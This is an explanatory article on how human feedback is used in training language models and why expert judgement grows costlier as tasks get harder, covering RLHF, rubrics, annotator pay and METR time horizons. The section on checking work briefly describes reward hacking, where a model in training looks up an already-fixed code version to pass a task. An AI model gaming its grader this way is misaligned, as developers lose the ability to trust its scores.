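# The Cost of Human Feedback in Training AI on Harder Tasks

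## How people take part in training, and how to count the cost

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word of a text, using a vast body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model fluent language and a good deal of knowledge, but the model does not yet reliably do what a user asks. In a later stage, called post-training, developers use human judgement to turn the model into an assistant. They pay people to write good answers, choose the better of two outputs, set problems and draw up marking criteria. Anyone paid to do this work is an annotator. An expert annotator has professional training in the relevant field, as a physician or a lawyer does.

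Human judgement costs more as tasks get harder. Most adults can say which of two summaries of a short post is better, but far fewer can say which of two legal opinions would hold up in court, and those who can take longer and charge more. Developers and researchers disagree about how to respond, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing at which stages of training people do this work.

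### The three steps of RLHF

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train one model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to produce outputs that the first model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the method its now standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

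First, annotators write demonstrations. They take a prompt, which is the user's request, and write the answer the model should give. The developers then train the model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write. For qualities such as tone or creativity, there is also no single correct answer to imitate. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

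The second step makes use of that. An annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better, which is a preference comparison. From thousands of these choices the developers fit a reward model, a model that predicts a score for outputs nobody has judged. They usually build it from a language model, replacing the last layer, which would predict a word, with one that gives a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

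P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, and the formula turns the gap between them into the probability that a person picks A. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Formally, they minimise the average of −log P over all the comparisons, where P is the probability of the annotator's actual choice.

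The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores. In practice, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this means the chosen answer is often just the less bad one, and both may be wrong. Annotators also sometimes make mistakes, even when one output is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

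Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each annotator by asking them to rank four to nine outputs at once. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily. The reward model overfitted when the team trained it on each pair as a separate example, meaning that it fit quirks of the sample and predicted new choices less well. The team had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

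The third step needs no annotators at all. The language model answers a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, so that the quantity the model learns to maximise is

r(A) − β × log[π(A) / π₀(A)]

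where π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives output A, π₀(A) is the probability that the model from the first step gives it, and β sets how much the penalty weighs. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of output that annotators have seen, because a reward model is a poor guide elsewhere. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed how poor. They trained a range of models to write summaries, some lightly and some heavily, against the same reward model. Light training improved the summaries in the annotators' eyes. Heavier training made them worse, and at the far end the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred.

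### Why developers must keep buying comparisons

A model's outputs change during training, so comparisons collected earlier no longer reflect what it currently produces. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

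In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put this into practice with a chatbot at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For about five weeks, they replaced the reward model and the language model roughly once a week and asked annotators to compare outputs from the newest versions. The models improved, but that could have been because the dataset had grown, so the team ran a controlled test with two datasets of equal size. One held about 44,000 comparisons from their earliest model. The other held about 15,000 each from that model, an intermediate method (generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward score) and the weekly models. Annotators clearly preferred the language model trained using the mixed dataset.

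Fresh comparisons are also harder, because two outputs differ less when both are good. The final reward model in that project predicted the annotators' choice 74% of the time on pairs from the earliest model, 70% on pairs from the intermediate method and 67% on pairs from the weekly models.

According to Lambert, developers buy comparisons from data vendors in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Comparisons tend to become outdated if the developer cannot use them promptly. Demonstrations stay useful longer because they do not depend on what the current model writes.

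### Verifiable rewards, training tasks and rubrics

In some fields, software can judge a model's work automatically. The resulting training score is called a verifiable reward. The software might run tests on a program the model has written or compare the model's result with a known answer. The check can be simple. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. But Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that most tasks lack the rule-based rewards that mathematics and coding have.

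Even where such rules exist, people still have to supply the training tasks. A task is a prompt together with a way of grading attempts at it, where an attempt is one complete try by the model. Supplying a coding task can mean writing the problem and the tests, and making sure that the tests pass correct programs and fail faulty ones. Many tasks also need an environment, the software setting in which the model works, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. According to Lambert, prompts and difficult tasks are now the other main focus of human data work, along with comparisons.

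Much professional work has neither a test suite nor an answer key. For a legal memo or a treatment plan, an expert can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A person or an AI grader (a model that scores outputs) marks each attempt against the rubric, and the total can serve as the reward. Rubrics for human markers came earlier. Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators written guidance for scoring summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary that stated anything absent from the original post could get no more than 5 for accuracy. The team used these scores to evaluate finished models and used comparisons for training.

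The expense of a training task lies in making it well. A task with a good test or rubric can be used to grade thousands of attempts, by this year's model and next year's, and it stays useful until the model succeeds every time. A comparison, by contrast, covers only one pair of outputs from one version of the model.

### Where the worry about cost began

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems behind accidents in machine learning, including an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but users can't do that after every practice run. Training therefore has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can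 pass that test by hiding the mess under a rug.

Amodei and colleagues proposed a way to make better use of a "limited oversight budget". The system would see its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and learn to predict it on the rest, perhaps choosing when to ask. They discussed this under the heading "scalable oversight", a phrase that now covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot cheaply or reliably judge unaided.

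A year later, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues had a working version. They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games by having people compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and a reward model judged the rest. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours. That work cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. The team inferred that further savings on human time would bring diminishing returns. That was reasonable for untrained people judging two-second clips, but the calculation is very different when a professional needs an afternoon to check one output.

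*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still says that human oversight "is, and will continue to be, expensive", and that it is too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model, even during training.

The first large programmes for language models required more reading than the Atari work but still relied mainly on generalists. Their sizes are below, with the 2017 experiments for comparison.

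| Source | Year | What annotators judged | Amount of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Short clips of games and simulated robots | 700 comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of posts on the website Reddit | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Answers to a wide range of written requests | About 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings |
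| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Helpfulness of replies in conversation | About 118,000 comparisons (44,000, 52,000 and 22,000 in three rounds) |

Small groups produced these datasets. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 annotators, and early in Anthropic's project roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Cost still shaped the designs. The summarisation data took thousands of hours of annotators' time and much of the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one verdict per comparison to cover more comparisons. They also wanted to train a model on an equal investment in demonstrations, but this was too expensive. Ouyang and colleagues likewise used one annotator for most comparisons "for cost reasons". Even so, they considered the whole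 exercise inexpensive relative to pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

### Counting the cost

Published figures come in different units, such as dollars per contract, hours per task or comparisons per dataset. A simple bookkeeping formula puts them on one footing. It is this reference's own device and does not come from the literature:

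Cost = N × k × t × w × (1 + q) / y

- N is the number of usable judgements the developer needs, or of usable demonstrations, training tasks or rubrics where people write instead of compare.
- k is the number of people who work on each item; three verdicts on one comparison still make one judgement.
- t is the time in hours that each of them spends on the item, reading included.
- w is the price of an hour of that person's work to the developer.
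- q is the extra share that goes on review, so that a q of 0.25 adds a quarter to the bill.
- y is the share of items that survive the checks, and it sits below the line because the developer also pays for the items it discards.

The Atari experiments are the simplest case. With N at 5,000, k at 1, t at a thousandth of an hour (3.6 seconds) and w a little over $7, the cost is about $36, with nothing added for review or waste.

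Because the terms multiply, moderate changes compound. Suppose a harder task takes twice as long, the people who can judge it charge twice as much per hour, and half of their items fail the checks when all of them used to pass. Each usable judgement then costs eight times as much.

The formula leaves out the one-time costs of writing the instructions, recruiting and screening annotators, and building the software they work in. It also assumes that a developer can get a sound judgement by paying for it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, distinguishes the high cost of having people evaluate a system often from the complexity that makes some behaviour hard to evaluate at all. The formula covers only the first difficulty. If no annotator can tell a good output from a bad one, nobody can measure y, and spending more on k, t or w may not help.

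## Why human feedback costs more as tasks get harder

Every term in the formula gets worse as the work gets harder. OpenAI has measured how long professionals take to judge professional work, job boards show what an hour of their time costs, and people who build training tasks have described, mostly without numbers, how much checking and discarding is involved.

### How long a judgement takes

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. The occupations come from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The OpenAI team recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation (the average was 14) and rejected more than 90% of applicants. These experts built tasks from their real work. Each task has a request, often with reference files,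 and a deliverable, the finished work the expert would hand over. The main results come from 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

To grade a model in GDPval, another professional from the same occupation reviewed the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. This took 109 minutes on average, whereas people comparing Atari clips in 2017 made the same kind of judgement in three to five seconds.

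The original expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the task, so judging took about 27% as long as doing. The working time is less reliable than the judging time because the experts reported it themselves, though reviewers from the same occupation checked it. The team took the judging time from monitoring software, counting only the first time each expert graded a given task. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean working time of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would bring the share closer to a fifth. The median task took five hours, a quarter took ten hours or more, and the longest took 100.

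Producing an attempt, by contrast, costs almost nothing. GPT-5 finished these tasks in about four and a half minutes for 76 cents, roughly 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than the experts. An expert then needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess the result. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that the 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 1.12-fold for a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it falls short. With the older GPT-4o, the professional would have finished sooner without any model. A developer collecting human judgements for training faces the same imbalance, since it can generate as many attempts as it likes but has to pay someone to read them.

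Harder work also tends to need more judges per item, the k in the formula. In GDPval, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 gradings per model. At $86 each, that would be about $170,000, although experts probably got faster when they graded the same task again. A single grade per attempt would have been unreliable, because two experts grading the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time.

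Patwardhan and colleagues also built an AI grader from GPT-5. It was much faster and cheaper than the experts and agreed with them 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. It did worse on deliverables from OpenAI's more capable models, and 12 of the 220 tasks were marked ungradable, for instance because they needed internet access. The team still recommends human experts and does not consider the grader a full substitute.

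Both agreement rates were highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell apart from a professional's. Judging gets harder as the model improves, as it did with Anthropic's chatbot, so feedback on the same task can become more expensive.

### What an hour of expertise costs

In GDPval, further experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. About 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. A generalist might well miss such a mistake, and developers pay more for people who will catch it.

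The extra cost depends heavily on who is hiring. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised pay from the job boards of platforms that recruit annotators. On 4 December 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For each field, the table gives the median rate at the best-paying and worst-paying platforms.

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
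|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the spread in pay reflects where platforms hire, but pay still varies considerably among roles open to US residents. In the site's combined category of law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24. For mathematics and science roles, the median for US residents across all platforms was $90 an hour.

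Generalist work pays far less. In late 2025 the data vendor Mercor paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for Meta, then ended the project and offered the same work at $16. The highest rates can be well above those in the table. In November 2025 Mercor advertised roles at $20 to $185 an hour, while Surge AI offered up to $1,000 to startup chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

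These figures are offers to workers, and a laboratory that buys through a vendor pays more. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. They report that part of a vendor's price covers its quality checks and supervision, and that laboratories now do more of this work in-house partly to avoid vendors' margins. Nobody in their account says how large the margins are, so the w in the formula is hard for outsiders to estimate. GDPval's dollar figures may also understate the cost. The team used median US wages, which come to about $47 an hour for judging, and notes that people this experienced probably cost more.

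### What expert annotators do all day

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for a 2026 feature in The Verge. Most of their work is writing. On a typical project, an annotator invents a request that someone in their profession might make, then writes the ideal answer (called a "golden output") and a rubric for grading answers. This can take several hours, and other annotators then review the work. Some annotators grade outputs against rubrics, and others grade the rubrics themselves. Others write out every step that led them to an ideal answer, phrased as a chatbot's internal reasoning, to train models on the reasoning as well as the answer.

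Developers often want only requests that their current model gets wrong, which annotators call stumpers. Finding one takes patience because models fail on unexpected tasks. A model might pass an advanced physics exam but tell a traveller to change between two train lines that don't connect.

The most elaborate projects simulate a whole workplace. Mercor puts lawyers, bankers or consultants into teams with their own email accounts and calendars, and has them produce a hundred or more documents for an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the documents to write questions meant to stump the AI, along with ideal answers and grading rubrics. One participant described writing for 16 hours a day over several days just to produce the documents.

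Some people enjoy the work, and a few are paid well for it. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Journalists can find the tasks familiar. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out that editors also judge whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

Hardly anyone doing this work can count on steady projects or pay, though. One writer Dzieza describes started a project she liked, but it was paused after two days, and a few days later she learned that the client had cancelled it. A later project was nearly the same, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model, with no extra time. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to reported this pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads that she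 was hired for and then fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

Part of the cause is how developers train models. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Once the batch is complete, work stops while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The next order may be for slightly different data, require only organic chemists, or go to another vendor. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the vendor's quote is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Vendors keep more people on call than they need, which is cheap because the workers are independent contractors without paid leave or benefits.

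Three class actions filed within six months accuse Mercor of misclassifying employees as contractors. One of Dzieza's interviewees called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

These conditions also distort the cost figures. A former television writer told Dzieza that he switched off the software that logged his hours so he could read instructions without being timed, and that he kept working unpaid when a task overran. Where people do this, vendors record too few hours, and a developer that budgets from those records will underestimate how long the work takes.

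### Checking the work

A founder quoted by Barber and Denain said that finding experts is the easier part, and that "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Several of their interviewees said the industry's main bottleneck is keeping quality up while producing more.

In GDPval, an example of careful checking, every task went through at least three human reviews and an average of five. A generalist first checked that the task met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the relevant occupation then judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. A third reviewer worked with the task's author on revisions until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened each task for errors and omissions, but only to give the experts suggestions.

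Reviewers look for annotators who have a chatbot do the work. A researcher told Barber and Denain that paying contractors does not settle whether they are "just using LLMs". Vendors forbid it because they are selling human expertise, and some install monitoring software to enforce the ban. Time pressure gives annotators a reason to break it. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose job was to stump models with requests for analytics dashboards. The vendor cut her target from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked one chatbot to write a request it couldn't answer, and asked another to make the text sound more human. The vendor had reduced the time per task but probably also the share of tasks that were usable, so each usable task may not have become any cheaper.

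Another check is the blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution. If a model fails every time, the task may be hard, or it may be impossible because the author left out a file or wrote a faulty test. A blind solve can settle which it is, while the model's own results can't. It is expensive because the second expert has to do the work, which at GDPval's averages takes 404 minutes and costs $361, compared with 109 minutes and $86 for judging it.

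A task also needs a grader that the model cannot fool. Models in training sometimes find ways to score well without doing what the task asks, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to fix a bug in an old version of a code repository may look up a later version that already contains the fix. One founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against this takes "many many iterations". Someone therefore has to review the request, the files, the solution and the scoring, and a fault in any one of them can ruin the rest.

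Neither Barber and Denain nor the GDPval team reports what share of items remain after all this, so the values for q and y in any estimate, including the one below, are guesses.

### When a task stops teaching

A task can pass every check and still be useless for training if it is too easy or too hard. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and seven of ten attempts pass. The average is 0.7, so each pass is 0.3 above it and each fail is 0.7 below it, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. If all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

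When the model passes a task with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one pass and at least one fail is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts and a pass rate of 50%, the chance that a group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is over 99%. At a pass rate of 2%, it is only 15%, so most groups waste computing. A developer can compensate on hard tasks by making more attempts. At the same 2%, a group of 64 is mixed 73% of the time. This fits Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people in the industry said they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

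One interviewee suggested dropping a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would still include both passes and failures 94% of the time, so the model could still learn from the task, but the computing would presumably do more good on something harder. Developers also buy some tasks that the model always fails, expecting it to become able to solve them after training on easier ones.

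Expert work in this form therefore expires, and sooner when models improve quickly. The developer then has to buy replacements, which raises N and are harder to make. One annotator with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 the models could find the right papers for almost any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to complete one. His project ended soon afterwards. Each usable rubric had been taking him three or four times as long as before, though his skill and hourly rate had not changed.

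### A chat comparison and a legal memo

The table applies the formula to two judgements. All the inputs are assumptions. The first column describes a generalist choosing between two chatbot replies, and the second describes two lawyers each judging a legal memo.

| Term | Chat comparison | Legal memo | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per person (t) | 5 minutes | 3 hours | × 36 |
| Price of an hour (w) | $20 | $150 | × 7.5 |
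| People per item (k) | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Extra for review (q) | 0.2 | 0.3 | × 1.08 |
| Share that survives (y) | 0.9 | 0.7 | × 1.29 |
| Cost per usable judgement | $2.22 | $1,671 | × 750 |

The times and prices are plausible. Three hours is longer than GDPval's average, but a long memo with source documents could easily take that long. The $150 is slightly above the best platform median for law, and the $20 is close to what Mercor paid for tagging videos.

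Feedback on harder tasks costs more mainly because it takes longer to give. Even if the lawyers worked for $20 an hour, the lowest platform median for law, their judgement would cost $223, or 100 times as much as the chat comparison. Using only one lawyer at the full rate would cost $836. Vendors do try to drive down pay, but finding a way for people to judge faster would make more difference.

Anthropic's 2022 chatbot project used about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness. These would cost about $262,000 at $2.22 each, and about $197 million at $1,671 each. Developers don't have to buy that many expert judgements, but a method designed around cheap comparisons would need to change to work for legal memos.

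### If tasks keep getting longer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on largely software-based tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A pass rate of one half is also close to ideal for training, so the tasks a developer most wants lie near the horizon and get longer as the horizon grows.

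A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows a little over tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.1). If judging an attempt takes a fixed share of the time needed to do the task, judging time also grows tenfold. At GDPval's share of 27%, an expert would need about 7 hours to judge an attempt at a 27-hour task. A year later, the task at the horizon would take a person 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, and judging an attempt would take about 73 hours. If the other inputs were the same as for the legal memo, the cost of one usable judgement would rise from about $4,100 to $41,000.

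This projection could fail in several ways. The horizon is uncertain because it is hard to time people on very long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks in the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and the organisation had to build longer ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that researchers had guessed how long the longest tasks take people more often than they had measured it. The best model at the time had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

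The growth rate looks more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would leave annual growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler did not test.

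Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the same proportional increase in task length is equally hard for AI at every starting length. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason not to extrapolate from the years when models' time horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. Projections from 2026 are less affected because current horizons are far longer than 30 minutes.

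AI's time horizon may also be much shorter on ordinary work than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the tasks worth judging come from work like this, they are much shorter than 27 hours and are lengthening more slowly.

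The weakest assumption is the fixed share, which rests on one average from one study. GDPval does not report judging time by task length, so it can't show whether the share rises or falls as tasks get longer. The share could fall if people can check parts of a long project separately, or if software does much of the checking. It could rise if one early mistake spoils everything after it and the reviewer has to retrace the whole project to find it.

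METR's figures come mainly from software, where tests can do much of the grading. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tenfold estimate is therefore best supported in software, where developers can most easily do without human judges, and is much less certain for legal memos and treatment plans.

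## The view that spending on expert work must keep growing

Some people argue that developers should pay these rising costs because human work limits what training can achieve. In their view, a developer that doubles its computing power without buying more and better training tasks will waste much of the extra computing. They therefore recommend that spending on computing and on training tasks grow together.

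Recent history partly supports this view. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, so for about 18 months its flagship models improved through post-training alone. Kourabi and Patel believe that demand for coding tasks to use in reinforcement learning (RL) is so high that buyers have acquired failed startups for their private code, which they can turn into more tasks.

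### What a cheap task wastes

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) quantify the argument in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They run Mechanize, which sells training tasks and environments to AI laboratories, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

A laboratory with a fixed budget can buy a few carefully made tasks or generate a great many by program, with less variety and less informative scores. Erdil and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on how much computing the laboratory will spend on each task. In August 2025 they estimated what that would be a year later:

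- **Price of computing.** The company xAI charged outside developers $15 per million tokens (word fragments) written by its model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the true cost, because a laboratory that trains on its computers gives up the chance to sell their output.
- **Length of an attempt.** Attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems then over a year old, averaged about 20,000 tokens. In Mechanize's experience, the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, which suggested 500,000 by mid-2026.
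- **Attempts per task.** They assume 64, the number they give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.
- **Reuse.** They assume that a laboratory uses each task in five training runs, counting research runs.

The cost of computing for one task in one run is then

500,000 tokens × ($15 / 1,000,000 tokens) × 64 = $480

and five runs bring it to $2,400. With the 100,000-token attempts of August 2025, the five-run total is $480, in line with their advice that laboratories should already be spending about $500 on making each task.

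The last step is to treat tasks and computing as complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. A laboratory that saves money by buying a $100 task and then spends $2,400 training on it puts the larger sum at risk, because a single faulty test could waste all 320 attempts. Erdil and colleagues compare this to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

They predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected laboratories to rely less on generated tasks and low-paid contractors, and more on full-time experts who spend months learning the work and building tasks one by one.

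### How much better is an expensive task?

Expensive computing doesn't by itself justify expensive tasks. It also has to be true that spending more on a task makes it much more useful, and Erdil and colleagues offer no measurement of this. A simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose that a task's usefulness grows as sᵃ, where s is the amount spent on making it and a is a number between 0 and 1. If C is the cost of the computing, then usefulness per dollar is

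sᵃ / (s + C)

which is highest when s = C × a / (1 − a).

When a is 0.5, doubling the money spent on a task makes it 41% more useful. The best price is then $2,400, the same as the cost of computing, and a $100 task gives 39% as much value per dollar as a task at the best price. When a is 0.1, doubling the money makes the task 7% more useful. The best price falls to $267, and a $100 task gives 97% as much value per dollar as a task at that price. The true relationship is probably less smooth. The first few hundred dollars may pay for finding a broken test, which makes the task usable, while later spending brings only minor improvements.

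The $2,400 may also be too high. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with the argument's direction but thought it overstated the next year's spending on an average environment, perhaps tenfold or more. He argued that laboratories train on many smaller tasks with shorter attempts, and that the prices they charge customers could easily be three times what computing costs them. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, the five-run total falls from $2,400 to $160. Greenblatt also noted that companies can buy more computing from a well-developed industry, but that spending on good environments is hard to expand quickly. He found it easier to believe that laboratories would pay such sums for some high-quality environments than for typical ones.

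Actual prices are between these two positions. Most of the prices reported in Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, were between $200 and $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Laboratories pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task or environment as they do when the vendor can also sell it to competitors.

Environments cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack would cost around $300,000. If the Slack copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Laboratories can lower the cost per task further by reusing environments for later models, as OpenAI does with the hundreds of website copies that Kourabi and Patel say it has bought.

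AI developers can also get software tasks without paying experts to write them. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process called SWE-rebench, which starts from about 450,000 code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub. It keeps those that come with tests, then runs the tests before and after each change to confirm that they detect it, which leaves 21,336 usable tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $2,400 each, these would have cost $59 million. The method works because programmers had already written the tests as part of their jobs. Lawyers and physicians don't produce anything similar in their work, so the case for paying experts is stronger in their fields.

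### Did human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang argue that laboratories were already spending more on people than on computing in 2024. They added up the estimated revenues of the large data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared them with the cost of computing for six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The estimated labelling revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

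The revenue total covers all of the vendors' customers and every model those customers worked on, including any they never released, while the computing total covers only the final training runs of six models. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments, generating synthetic data and other research. If final runs were half of research computing for the six models, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.5, and a smaller share would lower it further. However, the vendors' revenues leave out annotators whom laboratories employ themselves, which makes the ratio too low.

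The revenues are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang cite a report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put the figure above $1.4 billion. Zhu and Kang also calculate that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the labelling increase to Mercor's growth from a tiny base and don't expect it to continue. The 88-fold increase can't describe the industry's total revenue, because even with the lower figure for Scale AI, it would imply that the whole industry earned only tens of millions of dollars in 2023.

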